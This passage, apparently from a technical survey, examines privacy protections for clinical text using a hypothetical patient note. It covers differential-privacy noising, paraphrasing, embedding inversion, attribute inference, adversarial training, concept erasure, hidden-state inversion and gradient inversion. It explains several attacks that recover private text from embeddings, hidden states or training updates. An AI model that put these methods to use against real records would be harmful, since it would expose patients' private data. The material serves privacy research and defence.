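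In the local setting, the owner alters each text before sharing it, because nobody else is trusted with the original. Any two texts count as neighbours, so Mrs Keller's note and one about an 80-year-old man's broken hip must have similar chances of producing any given output. At a small ε, the output can therefore reveal almost nothing about either patient. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) observe in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* that people often respond by accepting a larger ε than in the central setting. A larger ε makes the text more useful to the analyst and possibly to the attacker.

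### Replacing words with their neighbours

In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) weakened the requirement differently, by letting the permitted ratio grow with the distance between the two inputs, from e^ε to e^(ε × distance). The idea comes from location privacy, where an app may learn roughly but not exactly where someone is. For text, this means that similar words stay hard to tell apart, though very different ones can be easy to distinguish.

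The mechanism adds a random vector to each word's embedding and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. The probability density of the random vector is proportional to e^(−ε × length), so long vectors become less likely as ε rises. To generate one, the program picks a random direction and draws the length from a Gamma distribution whose mean is the number of dimensions divided by ε. With 300-dimensional embeddings, the mean length is 30 at ε = 10 and 3 at ε = 100.

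Suppose the embeddings of "judge" and "lawyer" are 2 apart. Noise of length 30 is spread over 300 dimensions, so the typical shift along the line from "judge" to "lawyer" is only 30 divided by the square root of 300, or about 1.7. A shift of more than 1 toward "lawyer" puts the vector closer to "lawyer" than to "judge", which happens in about 28% of draws. If many other words are equally close, "judge" is very likely to be replaced. At ε = 100, the typical shift is 0.17, and "judge" almost always stays unchanged.

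The formal guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. For two words at a distance of 2, ε = 10 allows a probability ratio of up to e^20, about 485 million. Most draws in this example produce a vector less than ten times as likely to have come from "judge" as from "lawyer", but the hospital can only promise its patients the worst-case ratio.

The limit also loosens as texts get longer, because the distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words. The sentence about Mrs Keller has 15 words, so a sentence that differs from it by 2 at every word is at a distance of 30. At ε = 10, the permitted ratio is then e^300, a number with 131 digits.

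Feyisetan and colleagues do not claim to provide differential privacy in the traditional sense, and they warn that ε has a different meaning for each embedding model. They recommend choosing ε by running every word through the mechanism 1,000 times, then counting how often it comes back unchanged and how many different words come out. With 50-dimensional embeddings at ε = 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different words.

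An automated auditor tried to identify whose search queries had trained a model. With 300 dimensions, the auditor scored 0.36 at ε = 23, 0.85 at ε = 35 and 0.98 at ε = 52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Classifiers with two categories lost less than 2% of their performance when trained on noised text, but question answering was much more sensitive to the noise.

### What word noise leaves in place

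Mattern and colleagues object that the mechanism always outputs as many words as it receives, so its guarantee covers only texts of equal length. It also preserves word order, so if someone habitually writes "Today I feel great" instead of "I feel great today", the time will still come first even after every word has changed. The mechanism replaces each word without considering the others, which makes the text less grammatical. At ε = 8 with 50-dimensional embeddings, 17.3% of words changed to a different part of speech.

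To see how much this matters, they trained classifiers to recognise which of ten prolific IMDb users wrote a film review. One attacker trained on the original reviews, while a second, adaptive attacker knew the method and trained on noised reviews. The table also shows how well a classifier trained on the altered text could tell positive reviews from negative ones. In every column, 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

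| Text | Author, ordinary attacker | Author, adaptive attacker | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Word noise, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Word noise, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Word noise, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Word noise, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Defenders should plan for an adaptive attacker, because anyone can run a published noising method on their own training texts. Against such an attacker, noise at ε = 10 removed over a quarter of the sentiment signal but hid almost nothing about the author.

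Names can also survive the noise. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a short self-introduction that, after word noise at ε = 8, contains the words "i'm tony has i live in taichung, taiwan, but know want from nova scotia". The noise changed "come" but left the man's name, his city and his birthplace. This is probably because rare words have few close neighbours in the embedding space, so the noise seldom changes them into other words. The hospital needs the opposite, but "Keller" and "Graz" could survive while "was admitted" becomes nonsense.

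### Proofs with mistakes in them

A stated ε is reliable only if the proof behind it is correct. Habernal examined ADePT, a system from Amazon researchers that rewrites whole utterances. ADePT encodes the text as a vector, shortens the vector if its length exceeds a limit C, adds Laplace noise to each number and decodes the result into new text. The amount of noise must match the sensitivity, the largest possible difference between two inputs.

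The ADePT proof sets the sensitivity at 2C, the greatest straight-line distance between two vectors of length at most C. But Laplace noise must be scaled to the largest possible sum of absolute differences across coordinates, which can be greater. Habernal's two-dimensional counterexample uses the vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3), which are both within the length limit but differ by 8C/3 in total. In n dimensions, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. For vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers, that is about 6 to 32 times the published value, so a claimed ε of 1 would really be about 6 to 32.

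Other systems had similar problems. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) reports that Lyu and colleagues' 2020 method, and a later one that copied its analysis, understated ε by a factor equal to the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a common size, a reported ε of 1 would actually be 768. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) confirms the ADePT error by experiment and finds that DPText had no finite ε.

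These are mistakes in particular systems, and Feyisetan and colleagues' proof doesn't contain them. But to detect such a mistake, the hospital would have to check the proof or attack the system to test the claimed budget, because reading the rewritten notes would not reveal it.

### Reconstructing noised text

A language model can use the unchanged words in a noised text to guess the changed ones. Pang and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages with noise added to the words and asked them to reconstruct the originals. They counted an attempt as successful if the model recovered at least one identifying detail that the noise had removed. The best model succeeded on 94% of passages at ε = 12, 79% at ε = 8 and 12% at ε = 4.

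These rates overstate the danger to a private note because Pang and colleagues assumed that the models had seen the passages in training. Many models could name the host city of the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest without help. When the researchers fine-tuned smaller models and tested them on unseen passages, the best one recovered at least one detail in 64% of cases at ε = 12, but only 17.5% of the missing details on average.

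Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, applying four noise methods to Yelp reviews, mental-health blog posts and emails from the energy company Enron. They gave every text in a dataset the same total budget. These totals can get large. An average Yelp review has a total of 208 at ε = 1 per word and 4,172 at ε = 20 per word.

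Each language model received three pairs of noised and original texts, then had to restore the remaining noised texts. On Enron emails under one fairly light form of noise, an author-recognition attacker trained on original emails scored 8.7% on the noised emails, 29.2% after GPT-4o mini restored them, and 38.0% on the originals. But on Yelp reviews under strong noise, restoration lowered an adaptive attacker's score from 73.5% to 25.6%.

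Meisenbacher and colleagues' examples suggest that this happens because strong noise leaves mostly false clues, and the model writes a fluent text around them. The model probably also replaces the author's style with its own. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that data owners try the reconstruction themselves and consider releasing the result instead of the raw noised text. This uses no extra privacy budget, because processing the noised text cannot weaken the guarantee. For the same reason, a successful reconstruction shows that the chosen ε was large enough to allow it, not that the differential privacy guarantee failed.

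Their utility figures can also understate how much the noise harms accuracy. A classifier of Yelp reviews scored 93.2% on heavily noised text and 95.7% on the originals, but most of the reviews are positive, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would score about the same.

### Rewriting the whole text

Paraphrasing can change a text's length and word order, which adding noise to individual words cannot do. *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (2025) describes the move to paraphrasing as a response to the weaknesses of word-level noise.

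A language model writes a paraphrase one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the program limits the scores to a fixed range, each pick satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2 × (width of the range) / T. The privacy budget for the whole output is the sum of ε over all its tokens.

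Mattern and colleagues built a paraphraser from GPT-2. On the IMDb reviews, its strictest setting held the adaptive attacker to a score of 0.62 and kept a sentiment score of 0.40. Word noise at ε = 6 gave similar protection, with an attacker score of 0.58, but its sentiment score was only 0.22, so the paraphraser kept nearly twice as much of the useful signal.

However, the privacy budget that Mattern and colleagues report for their paraphraser is hard to believe. It runs from 0.05 to 10 per word, yet the attacker's score rises only from 0.62 to 0.66 over that range. If the model's word scores were limited as they describe, the most likely word at 0.05 would be only 5% more probable than the least likely one, and the output would be a random string of words. Yet by their own measure, the output was more fluent than the original reviews. *DP-GTR* (2025) calculates budgets from the scores that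 models actually produce. At a temperature of 1, it gives a GPT-2 paraphraser an ε of 176, where Mattern and colleagues report 1. The paraphrases did make authors harder to recognise, but probably without the stated privacy guarantee.

Later systems have budgets below 176, but they are still large. At the same temperature, *DP-GTR* lists 39 for DP-MLM, which replaces words using a model that fills gaps from context, and 53.4 for DP-Prompt, which prompts a language model to paraphrase the text. At 39 per word, the sentence about Mrs Keller would use 585. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) tested DP-Prompt at 137 and 206 per word, following the values its developers had used.

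With budgets of this size, a paraphrase may hide very little. For example, "Mrs Keller, a 47-year-old judge living in Graz, came into hospital on 3 March with hepatitis B" is a good paraphrase but does not protect her privacy. Pang and colleagues found that DP-Prompt left most identifying details in place. Its version of the Eurovision passage still named the city, the country, the singer and the broadcaster. Their reconstruction attack succeeded on at most 34% of these paraphrases, largely because so few details had been hidden.

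*DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) describes a system that encodes a whole document with BART, an existing language model, limits each number in the encoding to a fixed range, adds noise once and decodes the result into a new document. One privacy budget covers the entire text, so it doesn't grow with every word. But the noise has to hide the difference between any two documents. If the encoding has 1,000 numbers that each range from −C to C, two encodings can differ by up to 2C in every number. A small budget therefore requires a lot of noise, which may leave the decoder with little information about the original.

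### Adding noise selectively

Altering fewer words also preserves useful detail. SanText+, one of the methods Meisenbacher and colleagues tested, uses word frequencies in a reference collection to decide which words are sensitive. It then draws replacements at random, favouring words with similar meanings.

At ε = 1 per word, which totals 77 for an average Enron email, the adaptive attacker's score fell from 38.0% to 16.5%. On Yelp, where the total was 208, it fell only from 95.0% to 82.9%, and the sentiment classifier did no better than always answering "positive". On the mental-health posts, where the total was 304, the score of a classifier that sorted posts by condition fell from 71.8% to 64.8%.

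Selecting which words receive noise also requires deciding which words are sensitive, a problem that noise was supposed to avoid. The reference collection in this test consisted of film reviews, where "judge" may be common enough to count as harmless.

### Noising the characters of a prompt

Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, apply randomised response to each character. Their program, which runs on the user's computer, keeps a character with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. With two possible values instead of 94, the formula would give the same 75% chance of keeping the true answer at ε = ln 3 as the coin-flip survey.

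The program then sends the garbled prompt to a language model, which repairs what it can and carries out the task. The idea is that a model can restore common words from context but has little to go on for a rare name. On the i2b2 2014 clinical notes, GPT-4o mini restored these percentages exactly:

| ε per character | Sensitive words | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| 5.0 | 6.0% | 42.9% |
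| 5.5 | 17.9% | 70.0% |
| 6.0 | 33.9% | 83.1% |
| 7.0 | 74.1% | 92.5% |

Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend a setting of 5.5 for this model, at which summaries of the noised notes were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. In their comparison, this method generally kept summaries closer to the originals than word noise did at similar levels of protection. Notes redacted with Presidio also produced good summaries, but Presidio has no adjustable privacy setting.

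At ε = 5.5, each character has a 72% chance of staying unchanged, and all six letters of "Keller" stay unchanged 14% of the time. The whole sentence has 62 characters without spaces, so its total budget is 341. This is a very weak formal guarantee, so the protection depends on the observed difficulty of guessing names.

This difficulty protects Mrs Keller only partly. "Judge" and "hepatitis" are common words, and the method relies on the server being able to restore them. The count also treats a near miss as protected, so a name restored as "Stephenson" instead of "Stevenson" counts as protected. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a list of patients could narrow down the candidates. They tested only GPT-4o mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, both far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They advise setting ε against a strong model because it may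 undo the same noise more easily.

Mao and Zhao (2026), in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons*, do not use a privacy budget. They argue that noise damages tasks that depend on fine detail, and that methods that preserve meaning leave clues for an attacker. Their system, CROSS-MAP, uses a local model to change the subject of a text while keeping its structure, so that "the thief robs the bank" might become "the waiter wipes the table". The user keeps the list of substitutions and translates the answer back. This can work for a question about who did what to whom. By their own analysis, though, it has an advantage only when the task depends little enough on meaning. A discharge summary depends on it heavily, because a model cannot tell which of Mrs Keller's symptoms matter if the text it receives is about a different subject.

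## Hiding personal attributes in text embeddings

The hospital may send the search company only embeddings of its notes instead of altering the notes. An embedding is useful for search only if it preserves the note's meaning, which includes Mrs Keller's diagnosis, yet many organisations treat embeddings as harmless.

### What an attacker can get from a vector

The easier attack is attribute inference, which means working out one fact about a text from its embedding. The search company can do this the same way it handles a doctor's search, by embedding the phrase "hepatitis B" and ranking the hospital's vectors by how close they are to the result. If no single phrase captures the fact, the company can train a classifier on the vectors of texts for which it already knows the answer.

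Text vectors can reveal an author's personal attributes even if the encoder, the part of a model that turns text into vectors, was built for something else. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji. They predicted an author's race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age group with 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location.

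Inversion, the harder attack, reconstructs the words. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) recounts that earlier methods could not do this in a single step. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) solved the problem with Vec2Text, the method they present in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. One network guesses a text from the vector. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two vectors to write a better guess. The attacker repeats this correction up to 50 times.

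Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from vectors produced by GTR-base, an open model. Morris and colleagues also tried it on the first 32 tokens of clinical notes that contained invented patient names. It recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the extracts word for word, and it did worst on specific medical terms.

Longer texts are harder to recover. With an OpenAI model of the time, the exact recovery rate was 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. A single vector for a whole discharge note is therefore safer than a vector for each sentence. But search systems often split documents into short passages to get better results, and a hospital that does this makes its notes easier to recover.

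Elaasar and Lopes's 2026 attack on commercial models used the same method with only five rounds of correction and recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions. Training it for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. A higher recovery rate is probably possible, since Morris and colleagues more than doubled their own rate on GTR-base by keeping several candidate texts at each round.

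Attackers also need less access than they did in 2023. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes two newer methods that need little or no leaked data, though both still query the victim's embedding model. ALGEN (2025) uses a few leaked vectors to learn how to convert the victim's vectors into the attacker's own embedding space, where a text generator can decode them. Zero2Text (2026) needs no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Instead, a language model proposes sentences, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

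Keeping the embedding model secret may not help either. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an attacker who has stolen a database of vectors but has no access to the model that made them. A program learns to convert these vectors into those of a model the attacker does have, without examples of the same text embedded by both models. It is trained so that a second network cannot distinguish the converted vectors from the available model's real ones, and so that reversing the conversion returns the original vector.

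The converted vector was closest to the correct clinical record, out of 8,192, in 60% of cases for one pair of unrelated models and 1% for another. Jha and colleagues trained on a million vectors from each model, so someone who stole the vectors of a hospital with a few thousand notes would probably have too few to train the conversion. A vendor that stores vectors for hundreds of hospitals might hold enough.

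### Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each coordinate of the embedding. Morris and colleagues tried this with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.01. Search quality fell by about 2%, while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. They concluded that a little noise might stop naive attacks.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed the attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* specifically for this defence. Vec2Text fails on noisy vectors because it compares a noisy target with a noisy embedding of its own guess at the text. As the guess improves, the real difference between the two shrinks and the noise in both dominates the comparison.

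Their attack first trains a network to remove noise from the vectors without any clean examples. It uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the network's expected error from noisy vectors alone if the attacker knows how much noise there is. The estimated error rises when the network moves a vector far or reacts strongly to small changes in it. A network that copies its input moves nothing but reacts fully to the noise, so its estimated error equals the full amount of noise. The attacker can estimate the noise level by embedding the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

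Wang and colleagues scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vec2Text scored 0.63 on clean GTR-base vectors and 0.19 when trained and tested on noisy ones. The new attack scored 0.49 on noisy vectors, 78% of Vec2Text's score on clean ones. It raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49 on medical exam questions, which it had not been trained on, and scored 0.40 with twice the noise used in training.

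The texts were up to 32 tokens long, and the attacker could query the noisy embedding service freely. More noise would still defeat the attack, but in Morris and colleagues' test, noise levels above 0.01 also made the search much worse.

### Training an encoder against an attacker

Noise affects everything in a vector equally, whereas adversarial training aims to remove only chosen attributes while the encoder is still learning. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied it to customer reviews, aiming to predict the star rating from a vector that did not reveal the reviewer's age, sex or country.

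For each review, the training works like this:

1. The encoder turns the review into a vector.
2. A classifier predicts the rating from the vector, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts the author's sex from the same vector.
3. The program adjusts both networks to reduce their own errors.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the classifier's error and increase the discriminator's. To do this, it reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the encoder.

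In the notation of Li, Baldwin and Cohn, the objective is

min over θ_M, max over θ_D of X(ŷ, y) − λ × X(b̂, b)

Here θ_M stands for the weights of the encoder and classifier, and θ_D for those of the discriminator. The true rating is y, the true sex is b, and hats mark their predicted values. X is the cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer.

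Suppose the discriminator gives Mrs Keller's sex a probability of 90%. The discriminator's cross-entropy is then 0.105. If the encoder can lower the probability to 50%, the cross-entropy rises to 0.693 and the objective falls by 0.588λ. So λ determines how much accuracy on the main task the encoder will give up to hide her sex. Li, Baldwin and Cohn set λ to 0.001.

The table shows how often the discriminator was right, in percent, and an F1 score for the rating, which combines precision and recall.

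| Attributes protected in training | Age | Sex | Country | Rating (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 40.1 |
| Country only | 62.2 | 66.8 | 22.1 | 40.2 |
| All three | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 | 40.2 |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 | – |

Sex and country look almost completely hidden, with no loss of accuracy in predicting the rating. Li, Baldwin and Cohn call this surprising and offer no formal guarantee. Their measurements have a serious weakness, because they come from the discriminator that the encoder was trained to defeat.

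### Testing with a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg applied the same idea to about 166,000 tweets labelled by race and 160,000 labelled by gender and age. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that a random guess at any label would be right half the time. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its vectors, using the same design and the same tweets as for the training adversary.

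By the end of training, the training adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case, so the attributes seemed to be gone. The new attacker was much more accurate.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Fresh attacker after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
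| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

For gender, the training removed less than a sixth of the attacker's advantage over guessing. On tweets the encoder had not trained on, the more realistic case, the fresh attacker's accuracy for race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

The adversary used during training has to learn from embeddings that keep changing. The encoder can defeat it by representing the attribute in a form that this particular network doesn't currently detect, but a new attacker trained for as long as necessary on the frozen encoder's embeddings can still recover the attribute. If the attribute has only two values, the encoder can even make the adversary predict the wrong one with high confidence, and an attacker could then reverse the predictions to get the right one.

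Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leak of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed an attribute completely. Rare words contributed to the remaining leakage, probably because they appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

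*Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) describes an adversary that tries to reconstruct the text character by character, so the defender need not rely only on a list of private attributes. It also describes a method without an adversary, which discourages the encoder from grouping texts with similar private attributes. In disentangled representations, the encoder learns to put the attribute in one part of the vector and everything else in the other, and the owner shares only the second part. Developers often use an adversary to keep the attribute out of the shared part, so they also need to test that part with a newly trained attacker.

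For the hospital, a vendor's statement that "the adversary fell to chance" is poor evidence. The hospital should freeze the encoder, train several kinds of attacker on notes the encoder has never processed, and report the best result. These experiments hid facts about the author, but doctors write the hospital's notes, so it would need labels for the patient instead. It could try to hide Mrs Keller's sex, age and town this way, but not her hepatitis B, because the company has to find notes about hepatitis B.

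### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure changes the vectors after the encoder is trained. Its simplest form comes from research on removing social stereotypes from embeddings, known as debiasing. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) found that the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" points in roughly the same direction as the differences for many other gendered word pairs. The paper's neutralise step removes that direction from the vectors of words that should have no gender, such as "judge".

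Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, "he" is (0.6, 0.8) and "she" is (−0.6, −0.8). The gender direction g, scaled to length 1, is then (0.6, 0.8). Let "judge" be (1, 0). The calculation has three steps:

- The part of "judge" that lies along g is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- Subtracting 0.6 × g leaves (1 − 0.36, 0 − 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48).
- This vector has length 0.8, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6).

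Before the change, "judge" had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "he" and −0.6 with "she". Afterwards, both were 0.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, measures bias with the same similarities. A word's score is its average similarity to one set of words, such as male terms, minus its average similarity to another, such as female terms. "Judge" scores 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 before neutralising and 0 after. To compare two groups of words, such as career and family words, the full test divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. It then reshuffles the words between the groups many times to check whether chance could produce a difference that large.

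So neutralising removes exactly what this kind of test measures. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg instead took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of other words with about 89% accuracy.

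The bias remained in the relations between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words that had also been closer to "she". This couldn't happen in two dimensions, where neutralising leaves only a line, but in 300 dimensions it leaves 299 that can still hold these relations.

Linear concept erasure is meant to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Ravfogel and colleagues' *Null It Out* (2020) trains such a classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it used, and repeats this until new classifiers can't predict the attribute. LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), calculates the smallest change, on average, that gives every group the same mean vector. They proved that no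 linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector. This holds for any convex loss function, including those normally used to train linear classifiers.

This guarantee is real but narrow. Suppose the one number that remains is −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 0 for each of three women. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds, but a rule that answers "man" for any number other than 0 is right every time. Even a cut-off at −0.5 is right for five of the six, because the guarantee concerns the loss, not the number of correct answers. It also applies only to the data used for the calculation and may not hold for next year's notes.

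An honest-but-curious company can use any classifier it likes, including a nonlinear one, so linear erasure provides little assurance of secrecy. It may still be useful when the hospital controls what happens to the vectors next.

### Secrecy and fairness

Removing information about a person's sex from a text embedding can protect privacy by keeping anyone who sees the embedding from learning the person's sex. It can also promote fairness by keeping decisions based on the embedding from depending on that information. Sousa and Kern classify debiasing as data safeguarding and most bias tests as verification, though both mainly serve fairness.

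Suppose the hospital uses the vectors internally to decide who gets an early follow-up appointment. It already knows its patients' sex, so the vectors don't need to hide it from the hospital. If its model is linear, erasure with LEACE gives men and women the same average score, though the share of each sex above a cut-off may still differ. Elazar and Goldberg want vectors from which no classifier can recover the attribute, which is a stricter goal. They prove that, with balanced data, reaching it would also satisfy three common definitions of fairness, but they add that such vectors are very hard to obtain.

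Adversarial training can sometimes both hide personal attributes and reduce bias. *You Are What You Write* (2022) lists several works that use it to debias embeddings. Li, Baldwin and Cohn also used it on a program that labels parts of speech, to protect writers' age and sex. The program's accuracy gap between writers over 45 and those under 35 shrank from 1.5 to 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy rose for both groups, but the test had only 600 sentences.

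Secrecy and fairness conflict when fair treatment requires the hidden attribute. Normal haemoglobin levels differ between women and men, so a model that cannot tell them apart may misread women's results more often than men's. To check, a hospital has to compare the model's errors by sex, so it must keep the sex labels it would otherwise delete for secrecy. Adversarial training also needs these labels. The hospital can partly resolve the conflict by keeping the labels on its own machines and sending an outside company vectors with the attribute removed.

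Debiasing can also fail as a fairness measure. Sousa and Kern summarise an earlier review's warnings that researchers mostly test it on narrow tasks, that it can add noise and lower accuracy, and that hand-made methods may carry their developers' biases.

### Splitting a prompt between two machines

The hospital may want a large model to summarise Mrs Keller's note but have no machine big enough to run it. It could run the first few layers itself and send the intermediate results to a company that runs the rest. The company then receives a vector, called a hidden state, for each token instead of the text.

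Hidden states are even easier to invert than embeddings. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states in standard language models. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and the only difficulty is computing it efficiently.

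Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker tries tokens until one produces the observed state. The attacker then finds each later token in the same way, using the tokens already recovered. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, this recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also worked on two larger models whose weights had been rounded to four bits. The attacker needs the model's weights and the states at every position. A single final state also determines the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

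They conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. Some systems still treat sending hidden states instead of text as a privacy feature. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, describe a system that sends numerical features instead of raw prompts. They acknowledge that the cloud sees these features decrypted and that the system offers no formal guarantee. The user's device also sends each token of the answer to the cloud for checking, so a summary of Mrs Keller's note would reach the company almost in plain text.

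Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, try to remove the information before it leaves the device. They add a small adapter network after each of the first four layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, each adapter compresses each token's 4,096 numbers to as few as 256, then expands them again. They train the adapters against an adversary that guesses the tokens, while requiring that the rest of the model still predict the next token.

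The adapter replaces the hidden state instead of adding a correction to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that adding a small, fixed correction usually removes no information, because an attacker can undo it. When they tested such corrections, the success rate of the adversary used in training fell to about 50%, but a new attacker recovered over 85% of the tokens.

Their headline result for the replacement design is an attack accuracy of about 51% on airline reviews, medical notes and legal documents. They call this a drop of 37 to 43 percentage points, but their own comparison shows a drop of only 34 points for medical notes. They attribute the 51% to a fresh attacker, but their detailed results list the same figures under the training adversary. The table follows the detailed results and gives the recovery rates for a fresh attacker. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely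 next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Tokens recovered, with adapters | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 63.4% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical notes | 88.7% | 53.7% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal documents | 96.7% | 53.8% | 7.8 | 11.9 |

The adapters increased running time by only 5.6% to 8.4%. The loss of quality is a bigger problem, because the model's perplexity on medical notes more than doubled. Noorbakhsh and colleagues did not measure how this affects summaries, so the hospital would have to check that before relying on them.

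The protection also depends on the training, because 256 numbers can hold more than enough information to identify a token. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 possible tokens, which can be told apart with 15 bits, and 256 numbers would provide 256 bits even at one bit each. In one airline review, the attacker got the route wrong but recovered the airline's name. In Mrs Keller's note, an attacker might similarly garble the admission date but recover the correct surname.

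## Training on text without pooling or memorising it

The hospital's few thousand notes are probably not enough to train a good summariser, but it could train one with two other hospitals through federated learning, which keeps the notes at each hospital. Mrs Keller's note could still leak through the updates the hospitals exchange or through the finished model, and each route needs its own protection.

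### One round of federated learning

A coordinating server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes, so the copies end up with different weights.

| Hospital | Weight after training | Update |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| B | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.62 | +0.12 |

The mean update is 0.04, so the server sets the weight to 0.54. It does the same for millions or billions of other weights, then sends out the new model and starts the next round. In practice, a hospital with more notes often counts for more in the average.

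Each hospital sends the server a complete set of updates but never the notes themselves. Together, these updates can reveal the text of the notes, even though a single +0.12 reveals almost nothing about Mrs Keller.

### Reconstructing text from updates

The words in a training text are the easiest part to recover. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and in some models training on a text changes only the rows of tokens that occur in it. The server can then tell that a hospital's batch contained "judge", "Graz" and "hepatitis", but not in what order. Models such as GPT-2 and Gemma use the same table for input and output, so almost every row changes and the tokens are harder to identify.

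To recover whole sentences, the attacker looks for a text that would have produced the same update. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) gives the general recipe. The attacker starts with a random batch B, computes its gradient in the known model, and keeps adjusting B to minimise

D(∇L(B), ∇L(B*))

Here B* is the hospital's real batch, ∇L is the gradient of the training error, and D measures the distance between the two gradients. At the end, the attacker replaces each embedding in B with the nearest real token.

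Gradient inversion worked on images before it worked on text. Text is harder to recover because a small error in an embedding may produce a different word, whereas a small error in a pixel hardly matters. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), the first attacks on text borrowed the image methods and depended heavily on a lucky starting point.

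DAGER, a 2024 attack, uses algebra to recover tokens from gradients. In certain layers, the gradient is a combination of the input tokens' vectors, so the attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose vectors fit the gradient. The test stops working once the batch has about as many tokens as the vectors have dimensions, because then every token fits. It also needs a very precise gradient.

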